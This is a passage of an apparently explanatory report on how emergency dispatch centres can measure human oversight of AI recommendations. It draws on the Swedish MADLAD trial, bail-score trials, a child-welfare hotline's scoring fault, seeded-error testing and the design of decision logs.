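*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish MADLAD trial, which ran from February 2021 to December 2024 at the dispatch centre in Uppsala, and for the last six months in Västmanland too. Nurses there answer the calls and set the priorities, and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The trial covered moments when an ambulance came free and at least two adults with low-priority calls were waiting.

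The dispatcher ticked the patients she was considering and pressed a button. The software estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to the scripted questions. In the shown group, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk, in red if the software was fairly confident and in orange if it wasn't. In the hidden group, the system stored the scores but didn't display them. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, and she sent the ambulance to whichever patient seemed to need it most.

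The analysis covers 1,245 of these situations. The software's recommendation was hidden in 585 and shown in 660. Most involved two patients, so picking one at random would have matched the recommendation a little less than half the time. Dispatchers who couldn't see the recommendation matched it 54.0% of the time, which is not much higher, so their judgment of who was sickest often differed from the software's.

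With the advice hidden, dispatchers disagreed with the software in 46.0% of situations. With it shown, they disagreed in 19.1%. The share of would-be disagreements that the display converted into agreement is

$$\frac{a_{\text{shown}} - a_{\text{hidden}}}{1 - a_{\text{hidden}}} = \frac{80.9 - 54.0}{100 - 54.0} \approx 58\%,$$

where *a* is the rate of agreement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 65%, if each situation counts as independent.

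The formula comes from research on persuasion, such as whether watching Fox News makes people vote Republican. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) divides by the share of people who would not have taken the action without the message, because nobody can persuade those who already agree. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) defines a reverse rate, which here is the share of agreements that occurred only because of the display. That is 26.9 divided by 80.9, or about a third. A Swedish manager who cited the 81% agreement as evidence that dispatchers' own judgment matched the software's recommendations would be counting these agreements too.

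The 58% assumes that the display never pushed a dispatcher away from the software's choice, and it is too low if that happened. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) calls people who react that way contrarians, and *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) mentions distrust and annoyance as possible reasons. Suppose that in five of every 100 situations, a dispatcher would have picked the software's patient on her own but chose another because she resented being told. To produce the same totals, the display must then have switched about 32 decisions to the software's choice instead of 27, which is 69% of the decisions where dispatchers would otherwise have disagreed with the software.

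The calculation also assumes that dispatchers decided the same way with the recommendation hidden as they would have if the software didn't exist. This assumption is more doubtful, since the same dispatchers saw the software's advice on other calls.

### Were the overrides any good?

Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score when the crews arrived, or if the scores were tied.

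| How the patient was chosen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers, advice hidden | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers, advice shown | 68.3% |
| By following every recommendation | 72.2% |

Dispatchers decided better with the advice than without it, but they would have done better still if they had always followed it. They overrode about 126 of the 660 recommendations they saw, and made about 26 fewer correct decisions than the software alone would have made. So at least 26 overrides replaced the sickest patient with a less sick one, and at most 50 did the reverse.

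It would be reasonable to expect a dispatcher who sees the advice to drop her weaker objections and keep the stronger ones. There is little sign of that here. If the software was equally accurate in the hidden group, then for every 100 times dispatchers unknowingly disagreed with it, they made about 21 fewer correct decisions than it would have. For every 100 times they knowingly overrode it, they made about 20 fewer. They disagreed far less often once they saw the advice, but their remaining disagreements were about as bad on average as before. (These are differences between estimates that are themselves uncertain, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed.)

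The colours could have helped dispatchers choose when to override, because the software's red recommendations were correct 78.5% of the time and its orange ones 67.4%. But dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps they didn't notice the colour, or thought red meant urgency rather than confidence.

Spangler and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would have been 71.8% if dispatchers had followed every red recommendation and otherwise decided as they did. That is almost as high as if they had followed all recommendations. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the roughly 50 overrides of red recommendations, while the 70 or so overrides of orange ones had little net effect on accuracy. The overall override rate of 19% doesn't show this difference, and separate rates for red and orange wouldn't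 either, because they were almost the same.

The dispatchers may have had better reasons than these figures suggest. A patient in severe pain can have fairly normal vital signs, and a nurse who had spoken to him might rightly want him seen first. Spangler and colleagues also used a broader outcome that included treatment by the crew, hospital admission and death. By that measure, dispatchers at the first centre chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the advice hidden and 69.6% with it shown. But the software was trained to predict those same outcomes, so this is a less independent test of who was right.

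### How far to trust the Swedish figures

The trial's evidence of influence is much stronger than its evidence of better decisions. With this many cases, a 27-point gap in agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.8-point gain in accuracy barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs using a method that involves random draws. They say that changing the starting number for those draws can change whether the gain is significant. They had also planned for 1,500 situations, but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

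The unequal group sizes are more of a problem because they might affect the 58%. A fair random draw would rarely split the cases as unevenly as 660 to 585, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers tried again when the system hid the advice. Trying again with the same patients gave the same result, but adding another patient could produce a new draw. The researchers excluded most of these repeats. If dispatchers tried hardest to get the advice when they were unsure, the group that saw it would still contain more decisions on which they were ready to follow it, and the estimate of influence would be too high. The patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how unsure the dispatchers were.

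The trial also left out many of the cases in which a dispatcher has most reason to disagree. It included no high-priority patients, and dispatchers were supposed to exclude situations where distance or conditions at the scene mattered. The remaining cases were choices between, say, two elderly patients with vague symptoms. A dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed would probably follow a contrary recommendation much less often.

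The researchers planned the comparison of agreement in advance, including the split by confidence. They later added the calculation of what full compliance would have achieved, so it deserves more caution.

Another problem with any trial that hides advice case by case is that the share of cases with visible advice can change the influence the trial is trying to measure. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to decide consistently. Someone who sees a score for only half of her cases may ignore it or start guessing the missing scores, but she might follow it much more if she saw it every time.

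Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. They also show mathematically that randomising case by case gives a biased estimate if users gradually come to trust the tool too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to believe it.

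Spangler and colleagues found no trend over the years in the hidden group's accuracy, so there was no sign that dispatchers had learned from the software or lost skill. That test would miss a change in the first few weeks, though. They also report no evidence that compliance changed over time, but they estimated that the odds of a dispatcher following the advice fell by about 2% a month, just short of statistical significance. Over two years, the odds would fall by nearly 40%.

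Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising dispatchers instead of cases. Some would always see the advice, some never would, and the rest would start or stop seeing it at different times. If those who had just lost the advice decided worse than those who had never had it, the software would have weakened their skills. Unlike MADLAD, this design could detect that loss of skill, but it needs a lot of dispatchers. A centre with one ambulance dispatcher on each shift would have to join with others to run it.

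A centre that already uses its software on every call could hide a small random share of the recommendations, perhaps one in 20, so that dispatchers still see the advice almost as often as usual. But their decisions on those calls would show what they decide alone after years with the software, not what they would have decided if the centre had never bought it.

### The same test on judges

American courts have run the same kind of comparison with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The score came with a recommendation either to release the defendant on a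 signed promise to return or to demand cash bail.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, using early data on 1,891 cases. They agreed 69.9% of the time without the score and 75.5% with it. With the score, the judge was stricter where it recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release. These shifts cancelled out, so the totals suggested little overall effect. The judge released 705 people on a signature with the score and 705 without it, from groups of almost equal size. A dispatch centre that only counted how many calls got lights and sirens could miss its software's influence in the same way.

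*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. Its counts imply that judges agreed with the recommendation about 42% of the time without seeing it and 48% of the time when they saw it.

| | Agreement, advice hidden | Agreement, advice shown | Would-be disagreements converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish dispatchers | 54.0% | 80.9% | 58% |
| Wisconsin judge | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |
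| Utah judges | about 42% | about 48% | about 10% |

When they could see the advice, the Swedish dispatchers overrode 19% of it and the Wisconsin judge overrode 24%. Those rates are fairly close, but seeing the advice turned three times as large a share of disagreements into agreement in Sweden as in Wisconsin. The researchers could detect this difference only because they also knew what people decided when the advice was hidden.

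The score influenced the Utah judges least, even though they decided from written files without a hearing and so had less information of their own to weigh against it. They were also much harsher than the score, and set cash bail in many cases where it recommended release. Having a settled policy may protect people from a score's influence as well as good information does, though it doesn't make their decisions right.

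Resisting the score did no obvious harm in Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it every time would have led to more mistakes about who would miss court or be arrested for a violent crime. The trial seems to have involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

### Asking for a decision first

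A centre can also record the dispatcher's choice before and after she sees the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as a standard method in laboratory studies. The aim here is to measure automation bias, although having people commit to a choice first can also reduce it.

Recording a dispatcher's decision before she sees the recommendation shows which calls the advice changed and in which direction, whereas hiding recommendations shows only their average effect. A supervisor could then listen to the recordings of those calls. The dispatcher can also record how sure she was of her first decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving puzzles disagreed with an AI's answer 206 times. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would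 switch to its answer were 42% lower. A supervisor would therefore have more reason to worry if a dispatcher often gave up priorities she had been sure of than if she gave up guesses.

But recording an answer before seeing a recommendation changes how people respond to it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. Those eight revised 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final reports included 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the group that saw the flags from the start. They agreed with the AI less than the other group did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

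A centre that used this method for a month might therefore find that its software had little influence, then go back to showing the advice first and restore the stronger influence. The measurement is valid only while the centre keeps asking for the dispatcher's decision first. Doing so may not slow dispatchers much, since Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in how long the two groups took. But their radiologists spent about two and a half minutes on a typical image and had no caller waiting on the phone.

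### Withholding advice on live calls

A service needs a good reason to hide a recommendation, because hiding it could make a sicker patient wait longer. If the Swedish estimate is right, dispatchers put the less sick patient first in about six more situations per 100 when the advice was hidden than when it was shown.

The usual justification is that nobody yet knows whether the advice helps. When MADLAD began, its protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), called the technique promising but largely untested. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) had already found that an earlier version predicted hospital admission, critical care and death better than the nurses' priorities did. But that study used records of past calls, so it couldn't show whether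 dispatchers would make good use of the scores. Lee and colleagues still want more testing in real dispatch centres before such systems become routine.

The trial also limited the possible harm. Patients in the hidden group received the service's normal care, and the trial excluded the most urgent calls. A committee watched for safety problems and found none.

Callers couldn't consent in advance, because nobody can explain a trial to someone who is asking for an ambulance. The Swedish ethics board waived prior consent, and the researchers wrote to patients afterwards and let them withdraw their data, though by then it was too late to change who had gone first. Someone withdrew in 250 of 1,495 situations, or 17%. The study lost data as a result, and the withdrawals suggest that a fair number of patients minded being included.

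Hiding the advice is harder to justify once there is good evidence that it helps. A centre could then limit the test to decisions where a mistake would do little harm, such as a choice between two ambulances a minute apart. It could also ask for the dispatcher's decision first on a random sample of calls, then reveal the advice before any vehicle leaves the station. The advice would still be available on every call, although the radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that it would sometimes come too late to change the dispatcher's mind. Neither approach suits a cardiac-arrest alert, where a delay of seconds matters.

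### Influence is not the same as bias

The Swedish software picked the sickest patient more often than the dispatchers did alone, so on average they were right to let it influence them. The 58% measures how much the display changed their decisions, and it would be the same whether they checked the advice or followed it blindly.

Whether a decision shows automation bias depends on how the dispatcher reached it. Suppose the software's mark appears beside a patient she had ranked second. She asks the nurse about him again, learns that he could hardly finish a sentence, and sends him the ambulance. The software influenced her, but she checked the evidence. If she sends the ambulance without asking, that may well be automation bias, even if he turns out to be the sicker patient.

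The timing of the Swedish decisions fits both explanations. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 202 seconds with the advice hidden and 96 seconds with it shown. Dispatchers may have settled easy cases faster, or they may have cut short their conversations with the nurses. The trial didn't record what they discussed.

Low influence doesn't prove good judgement either. The software would have no influence on a dispatcher who never looks at the screen, but she would also miss its good advice.

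Advice does harm when a dispatcher who would have decided correctly without it decides wrongly with it. The Swedish display raised agreement with the software by 26.9 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.8, so some of the changes may have been for the worse. If the display never pushed anyone away from the software's choice, it could have turned a correct decision into a wrong one in between none and ten of every 100 situations. Narrowing that range would require separate agreement figures for the cases where the software was wrong, which Spangler and colleagues don't report.

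## Do dispatchers catch the recommendations that are wrong?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of wrong recommendations emergency dispatchers catch. The closest evidence from real calls comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault caused staff to see some wrong risk scores. They followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, but the difference was modest where overruling the software was hardest. A dispatch centre can test its dispatchers by planting wrong recommendations in simulated calls and counting how many they overrule.

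### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Workers at the Allegheny County hotline take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. They have the caller's account and the county's records on the family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016, the county added a program that condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a greater risk that the county will remove a child from the home or receive another call about the family.

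The program marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation if the child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, but the worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

For some families, the program's database queries returned zeros where the records contained information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. These errors let the researchers study how people respond to wrong scores in real cases. They say it would have been unethical to create such errors for an experiment.

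Workers sent 66% of the cases with a mandatory flag to investigation. When the flag was an error, they sent 57%, so they caught 43% of the wrong flags. But they also rejected many correct ones. The 66% includes the wrong flags, so the rate for correct flags alone must be higher. If one flag in five was wrong, for example, workers accepted about 68% of the correct flags. Rejecting 43% of wrong flags and 32% of correct ones is only somewhat better than rejecting a third of all flags at random. At those rates, *d′*, which measures how well people tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, is about 0.3, compared with 3.17 at the invented Centre A.

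Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones to investigation, but only about 30% of the others. This is the more encouraging result for dispatch, where the most dangerous error is a priority that is too low. However, a dispatcher who has to overrule a definite "low priority" faces a harder task than these workers, who saw a middling score and didn't need a supervisor's approval to investigate.

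The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could open the correct records even when the program had misread them. A worker who read about three earlier investigations and based her decision on them would have made up for the error without thinking about the score. That is still independent judgement, but it depended on access to the correct records. A dispatcher has no correct copy to consult when the vehicle-tracking feed freezes and her map freezes with it.

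They did take the program into account, though. After it arrived, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while still investigating about 45% of cases overall. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well.

Workers investigated cases that deserved a mandatory flag about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the errors did no harm in the most serious cases, but if seeing the right score made no difference, it isn't clear why workers investigated 71% of such cases after the program arrived, up from 58% before. Large errors were uncommon, so the estimate for those cases may be imprecise.

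All of these figures depend on treating the corrected score as the right answer, although it is only the same model's prediction from better data. A worker who rightly disregarded a correctly calculated but misleading score would count as making a mistake. Later events give the corrected scores some support, because the underestimated cases do seem to have been more serious. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, but only 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families that the hotline had screened out, so this check can't measure how many children the workers missed.

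### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a recommendation that a tester deliberately makes wrong, under safe conditions, to see whether the human catches it. The tester knows the right answer and can choose which kinds of error to include.

Airports have long done something similar with baggage screeners. Their software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, a message shows whether it was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Another message appears if she misses a projection (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). In the European Union, screeners who detect too few projections have to take extra training.

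Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a projection to 2.9% of bags. To find out whether the screeners' results reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners.

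Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those whose detection rate for projections was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so their results on projections overstated how well they caught real items. This may be because some projections look fake and because screeners come to recognise images they have seen before. Screeners thought about a third of the images at one airport were unrealistic, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), as cited by Buser and colleagues.

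The airport's system recorded how many projections screeners caught, but not how often they suspected a harmless bag. A dispatch centre that copied this design would also need to measure how often dispatchers override correct recommendations.

The X-ray machines in this study also had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners weren't overruling a machine's advice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closer to testing that, using an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts rated 12 videos by themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

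The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they were doing more than guessing. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. A test of large errors would therefore overstate how well people catch subtle ones. The researchers discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or couldn't have spotted the error from the video alone.

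Dong and colleagues found that experts rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's score was wrong. This isn't necessarily a failure, because each expert had recorded a rating before seeing the AI's, and keeping that rating was often the right response to a bad score. A dispatcher who sees the recommendation first has to act to correct it, and this experiment doesn't show how often dispatchers would do so.

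### Why people miss rare errors

The experts saw altered scores for more than a quarter of the ratings. Dispatchers using good software might see a wrong recommendation once in 100 calls, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists read so many other mammograms that only about 1% of all the cases they saw had cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

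| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work, so those seven were visible. Other differences between a clinic and a laboratory could explain part of the gap, but radiologists would probably try harder when they think the patients are real. Evans and colleagues suggest that when something is rare, people stop looking for it sooner and need stronger evidence before they report it. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes people looking at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

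Training doesn't remove the problem. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in airport screeners too. It may be worst for unusual kinds of target. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) used data from millions of rounds of a baggage-screening phone game and found that players were very bad at detecting items that almost never appeared. In dispatch, the equivalent might be a stroke that the software classes as a fall, if most of its errors are false cardiac-arrest alerts.

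All of this research concerns looking for objects in images, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a dispatcher is listening to a caller. But a simulator session in which every third recommendation is wrong would probably give too high a catch rate, because the dispatcher would soon learn to distrust the software and check everything.

Airports use projections partly to keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. Research gives only limited support for doing this in dispatch. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried several ways to help people find rare targets, and only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though it also caused more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting extra cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Seeded errors are therefore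 easier to justify as a way to measure dispatchers' performance than as a way to improve it.

### A test that puts no caller at risk

Projecting a fake gun onto a bag's X-ray does little harm because the screener can still look at the real bag again. The inserted mammograms were also safe, because radiologists read them hours or days after the scan, the patients' names were fictitious, and the researchers kept the results out of the official records.

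A live emergency call has no such safeguard. If a tester changes a stroke patient's priority from high to low and the dispatcher misses it, the patient waits longer. The software could show the correct priority after she decides, but she would then have to reconsider the call, and a fault in the test system could leave the wrong priority in place. Even a fake call would occupy a dispatcher while real callers waited, and she might send an ambulance. Dispatchers who learned that testers sometimes planted wrong recommendations might also start to reject correct ones.

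Simulated calls avoid these dangers, and some dispatch centres already have the equipment. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in Nashville in which an AI plays the caller over the same telephone interface staff use at work. In six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions, all kept separate from live calls. *Sim911* (Chen, Chason and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, built from 11,841 archived calls, that could imitate callers who were anxious or spoke limited English. These systems test how well trainees question callers. To test overrides, a centre would have to add its dispatch software's recommendations to the screen and make some of them wrong.

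In *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017), 53 Swedish call-takers each handled 26 calls that actors performed from scripts based on real recordings. The call-takers used the same kind of equipment as in the operational centre. Eight experts had already agreed on the correct priority for each script.

Using the protocol they already knew, the call-takers chose the correct priority only 55% of the time. Most of their errors were priorities that were too high. So if a dispatcher accepts a seeded error, she may have been misled by it, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. A test can separate the two as follows:

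1. The centre picks old calls on which its software really made an error, and experts agree on the right priority and on what in the call reveals it.
2. An actor or an AI plays the caller, so that the dispatcher can ask questions.
3. A random draw decides whether the dispatcher sees the correct recommendation, the wrong one or none.
4. The centre mixes these calls with many others on which the recommendation is correct.

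Suppose 60 dispatchers take a call about a stroke that sounds like a fall. Twenty see no recommendation, 20 see a wrong one, and 20 see the correct one. Fifteen of those who see no recommendation give the call a high priority, but only eight of those who see the wrong one do. The wrong recommendation seems to have misled nearly half of the dispatchers who would otherwise have got it right. The false override rate is the share of dispatchers shown the correct recommendation who override it.

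The same design can test omission errors. The caller describes slow, gasping breaths, and the software raises no cardiac-arrest alert. The tester checks whether the dispatcher starts giving chest-compression instructions anyway.

Playing back a recorded call takes fewer resources than simulating a caller, but the dispatcher can't ask the daughter whether her father can lift his arm. Playback therefore tests only whether the dispatcher notices evidence that the original call-taker obtained. It works better for testing the choice of vehicle. A centre could replay the map and radio traffic from an old shift, freeze one ambulance's position on the map, and let the crew give its true location over the radio.

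*LogiDebrief* (2025) used scripted mistakes to test an automated reviewer of 911 calls. Professional call-takers made few errors in the 1,244 real calls available, so the developers also wrote calls in which the call-taker left out required questions, such as which animal had bitten the caller. Having written the omissions, they knew which ones the reviewer should find.

### How many errors to plant

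Suppose a centre wants to show that its dispatchers miss fewer than 5% of the software's errors. If they really miss a share *m*, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is

$$(1-m)^n.$$

With *m* at 5%, that chance falls below 5% once *n* reaches 59, because 0.95^59 is about 0.0485. If dispatchers catch all 59 errors, the centre can say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such errors. If they miss one, the centre needs 93 seeded errors in total for the same claim.

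The centre could instead look for errors in its ordinary work, but it would have to review far more recommendations, about 100 for each error if 1% are wrong.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed, if dispatchers catch all of them | Ordinary recommendations needed, if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They miss fewer than 20% | 14 | About 1,400 |
| They miss fewer than 10% | 29 | About 2,900 |
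| They miss fewer than 5% | 59 | About 5,900 |
| They miss fewer than 1% | 299 | About 29,900 |

A dispatcher who handles 200 recommendations a month would take almost two and a half years to see 5,900. Reviewers would also have to judge all of them, and if they misjudged even a small share, the correct recommendations they marked as wrong could outnumber the ones that really were wrong.

Seeded errors have to be fairly rare for dispatchers to behave normally, so seeding saves less work than it appears to in the table. With one error in every 20 calls, 59 errors require 1,180 simulated calls. At 3.5 minutes each, the average length that Chen and colleagues give for real calls, that is about 69 hours. Torlén's study had 1,293 usable calls, so a test of this size is feasible. With one error in every 100 calls, the total rises to about 344 hours, or roughly seven hours for each of 50 dispatchers.

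Catching all 59 errors is also a demanding standard, since dispatchers with a true catch rate of 97% have only a 17% chance of meeting it. Based on the experiments so far, most centres should expect a much lower catch rate. If so, it makes more sense to estimate the rate than to test for near perfection. For example, if dispatchers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

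These calculations treat each seeded error as an independent trial. If the same few dispatchers take most of the calls, or the centre uses one script many times, the results are less certain than they look. Fifty-nine errors spread over 50 dispatchers are also too few to assess any one dispatcher. At the airport, comparing individual screeners even roughly took about 100 projections each in the early years, and nearly twice as many later, when most screeners scored highly. Catching 59 strokes that the software had classed as falls also would not show that dispatchers notice missed cardiac arrests.

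The results also go out of date. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* whether to repeat such tests after each software update or change of staff, which the law does not yet specify. An update that changes which errors the software makes is a good reason to repeat the test, because the old seeded errors may no longer resemble the real ones.

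### Do people behave as usual in a test?

People often follow rules better when they know someone is watching. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* found that staff at a teaching hospital cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that required it when observers watched openly, and on 55% when observers watched in secret. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. American infection-control guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, therefore advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care.

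A dispatcher in a simulator knows that it is a test, and no other callers are waiting unless the centre simulates them too. She will probably check more than she would at work. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. If dispatchers miss 60% of seeded errors when they know that someone is assessing them, they are unlikely to catch most errors on a busy night. If they catch 95%, they have shown that they can recognise the errors, but not that they usually do. (A poor result could still mislead if the AI caller was unconvincing or the staff didn't take the exercise seriously.)

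Telling people about a test in general terms, without saying when it will happen, reduces the problem. The radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, but none reported recognising an inserted mammogram. A dispatch centre could tell staff that some training sessions will include wrong recommendations, then run many sessions without any. It would also have to keep replacing the scripts, since staff discuss them with each other. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but its screeners' scores still rose, perhaps partly because they had become familiar with the images.

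A centre can check its simulator results against real faults. If it discovers that an update gave some falls too low a priority for a week, the supplier can rerun the corrected software on those calls, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the hotline's scores. The centre can then see how many of the wrong priorities its dispatchers raised when they did not know anyone would check.

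## What must a decision log record, and how can its figures mislead?

A decision log must record what the software recommended, what the dispatcher knew when she decided, what she chose and what happened to the patient. With only the recommendation and the final choice, reviewers can calculate an override rate but can't interpret it. Even a complete log can mislead if a centre counts the wrong things, or if its staff have reasons to approve recommendations they doubt.

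### The fields and what each is for

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, treats a person's decision as evidence. The record of each decision includes who approved, what authority she had, what information the system presented, what she decided and when, and any changes she made. A dispatch centre would also need to record her earlier opinion, her workload and the outcome, because the tests of oversight depend on them.

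| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, software version and inputs | What was the advice, and can someone recalculate it after a fault? |
| Time the recommendation appeared, or a note that the system hid it | Did the dispatcher see it before she decided? |
| Notes, maps and phone lines she had open | What could she have checked it against? |
| Provisional choice | Did the advice change her mind? |
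| Final decision, its time and who made it | Was it an override, an approval or a timeout? |
| Reason | What did she know that the software didn't? |
| Calls waiting and vehicles free | How much time and choice did she have? |
| Outcome | Was the recommendation right? |

The version number is useful only if the supplier keeps the old versions. Otherwise, nobody can rerun past calls to find out which recommendations a fault affected.

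The provisional choice will be blank on most calls, since few centres ask dispatchers to decide before they see the advice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, suggests tracking the share of decisions that have such an earlier judgement and auditing records for missing fields. In a dispatch room, most of the blanks will probably come from the busiest nights, so an analyst who discards incomplete entries would lose records from the nights that most need examining.

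A log of what a dispatcher had open shows only what she could have read. Among student prescribers who opened the page on a safe drug that had been wrongly flagged, almost half still did not prescribe it.

### One call in the log

Here is an invented entry for a call about a father who has fallen, at a centre that asks for a provisional choice first.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs, 03:10:36 | Man, 71, fell in kitchen, awake, no bleeding |
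| Provisional choice, 03:10:40 | Low priority |
| Recommendation, shown 03:10:41 | Low priority (software version 4.2) |
| Open on her desk | Caller's line, call notes |
| New information, 03:11:05 | Cannot lift his left arm |
| Final decision, 03:11:09 | High priority, dispatcher 27 |
| Reason | Possible stroke, arm weakness |
| Workload | Three calls waiting, two ambulances free |
| Outcome | Crew found left-sided weakness, hospital confirmed a stroke |

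A bare override count would record this as a dispatcher catching the software's mistake. But she had also chosen a low priority at first, and she changed her mind because of arm weakness, a symptom the software never received. Although she deserves credit for acting on it within four seconds, the entry can't show whether she would have overruled the software if it had considered the arm weakness and still recommended a low priority.

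### One month, four override rates

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for records of people working with AI agents. The draft is meant for many kinds of work, from customer support to healthcare and manufacturing, and much of it would apply to dispatch. Each override record contains the original output, an itemised list of changes, the result, the reviewer, their reason and the time.

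An optional field records whether the reviewer refined the original decision or replaced it. A dispatcher who adds a gate code to the ambulance's instructions refines the decision, while one who changes the priority from low to high replaces it. Shahid and colleagues point out that the two kinds of change need different remedies. If reviewers mostly refine decisions, the software is making the right ones but presenting them badly, whereas if they mostly replace them, it is making the wrong ones.

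Suppose a centre's software makes 1,000 recommendations in a month. In 150 cases, the dispatcher has already sent an ambulance by the time the recommendation appears, and in 45 of these the dispatcher's choice differs from the recommendation. Another 250 recommendations take effect automatically because nobody responds within ten seconds. Dispatchers answer the remaining 600. They accept 540 unchanged, correct a detail in 36, and change the priority or vehicle in 24.

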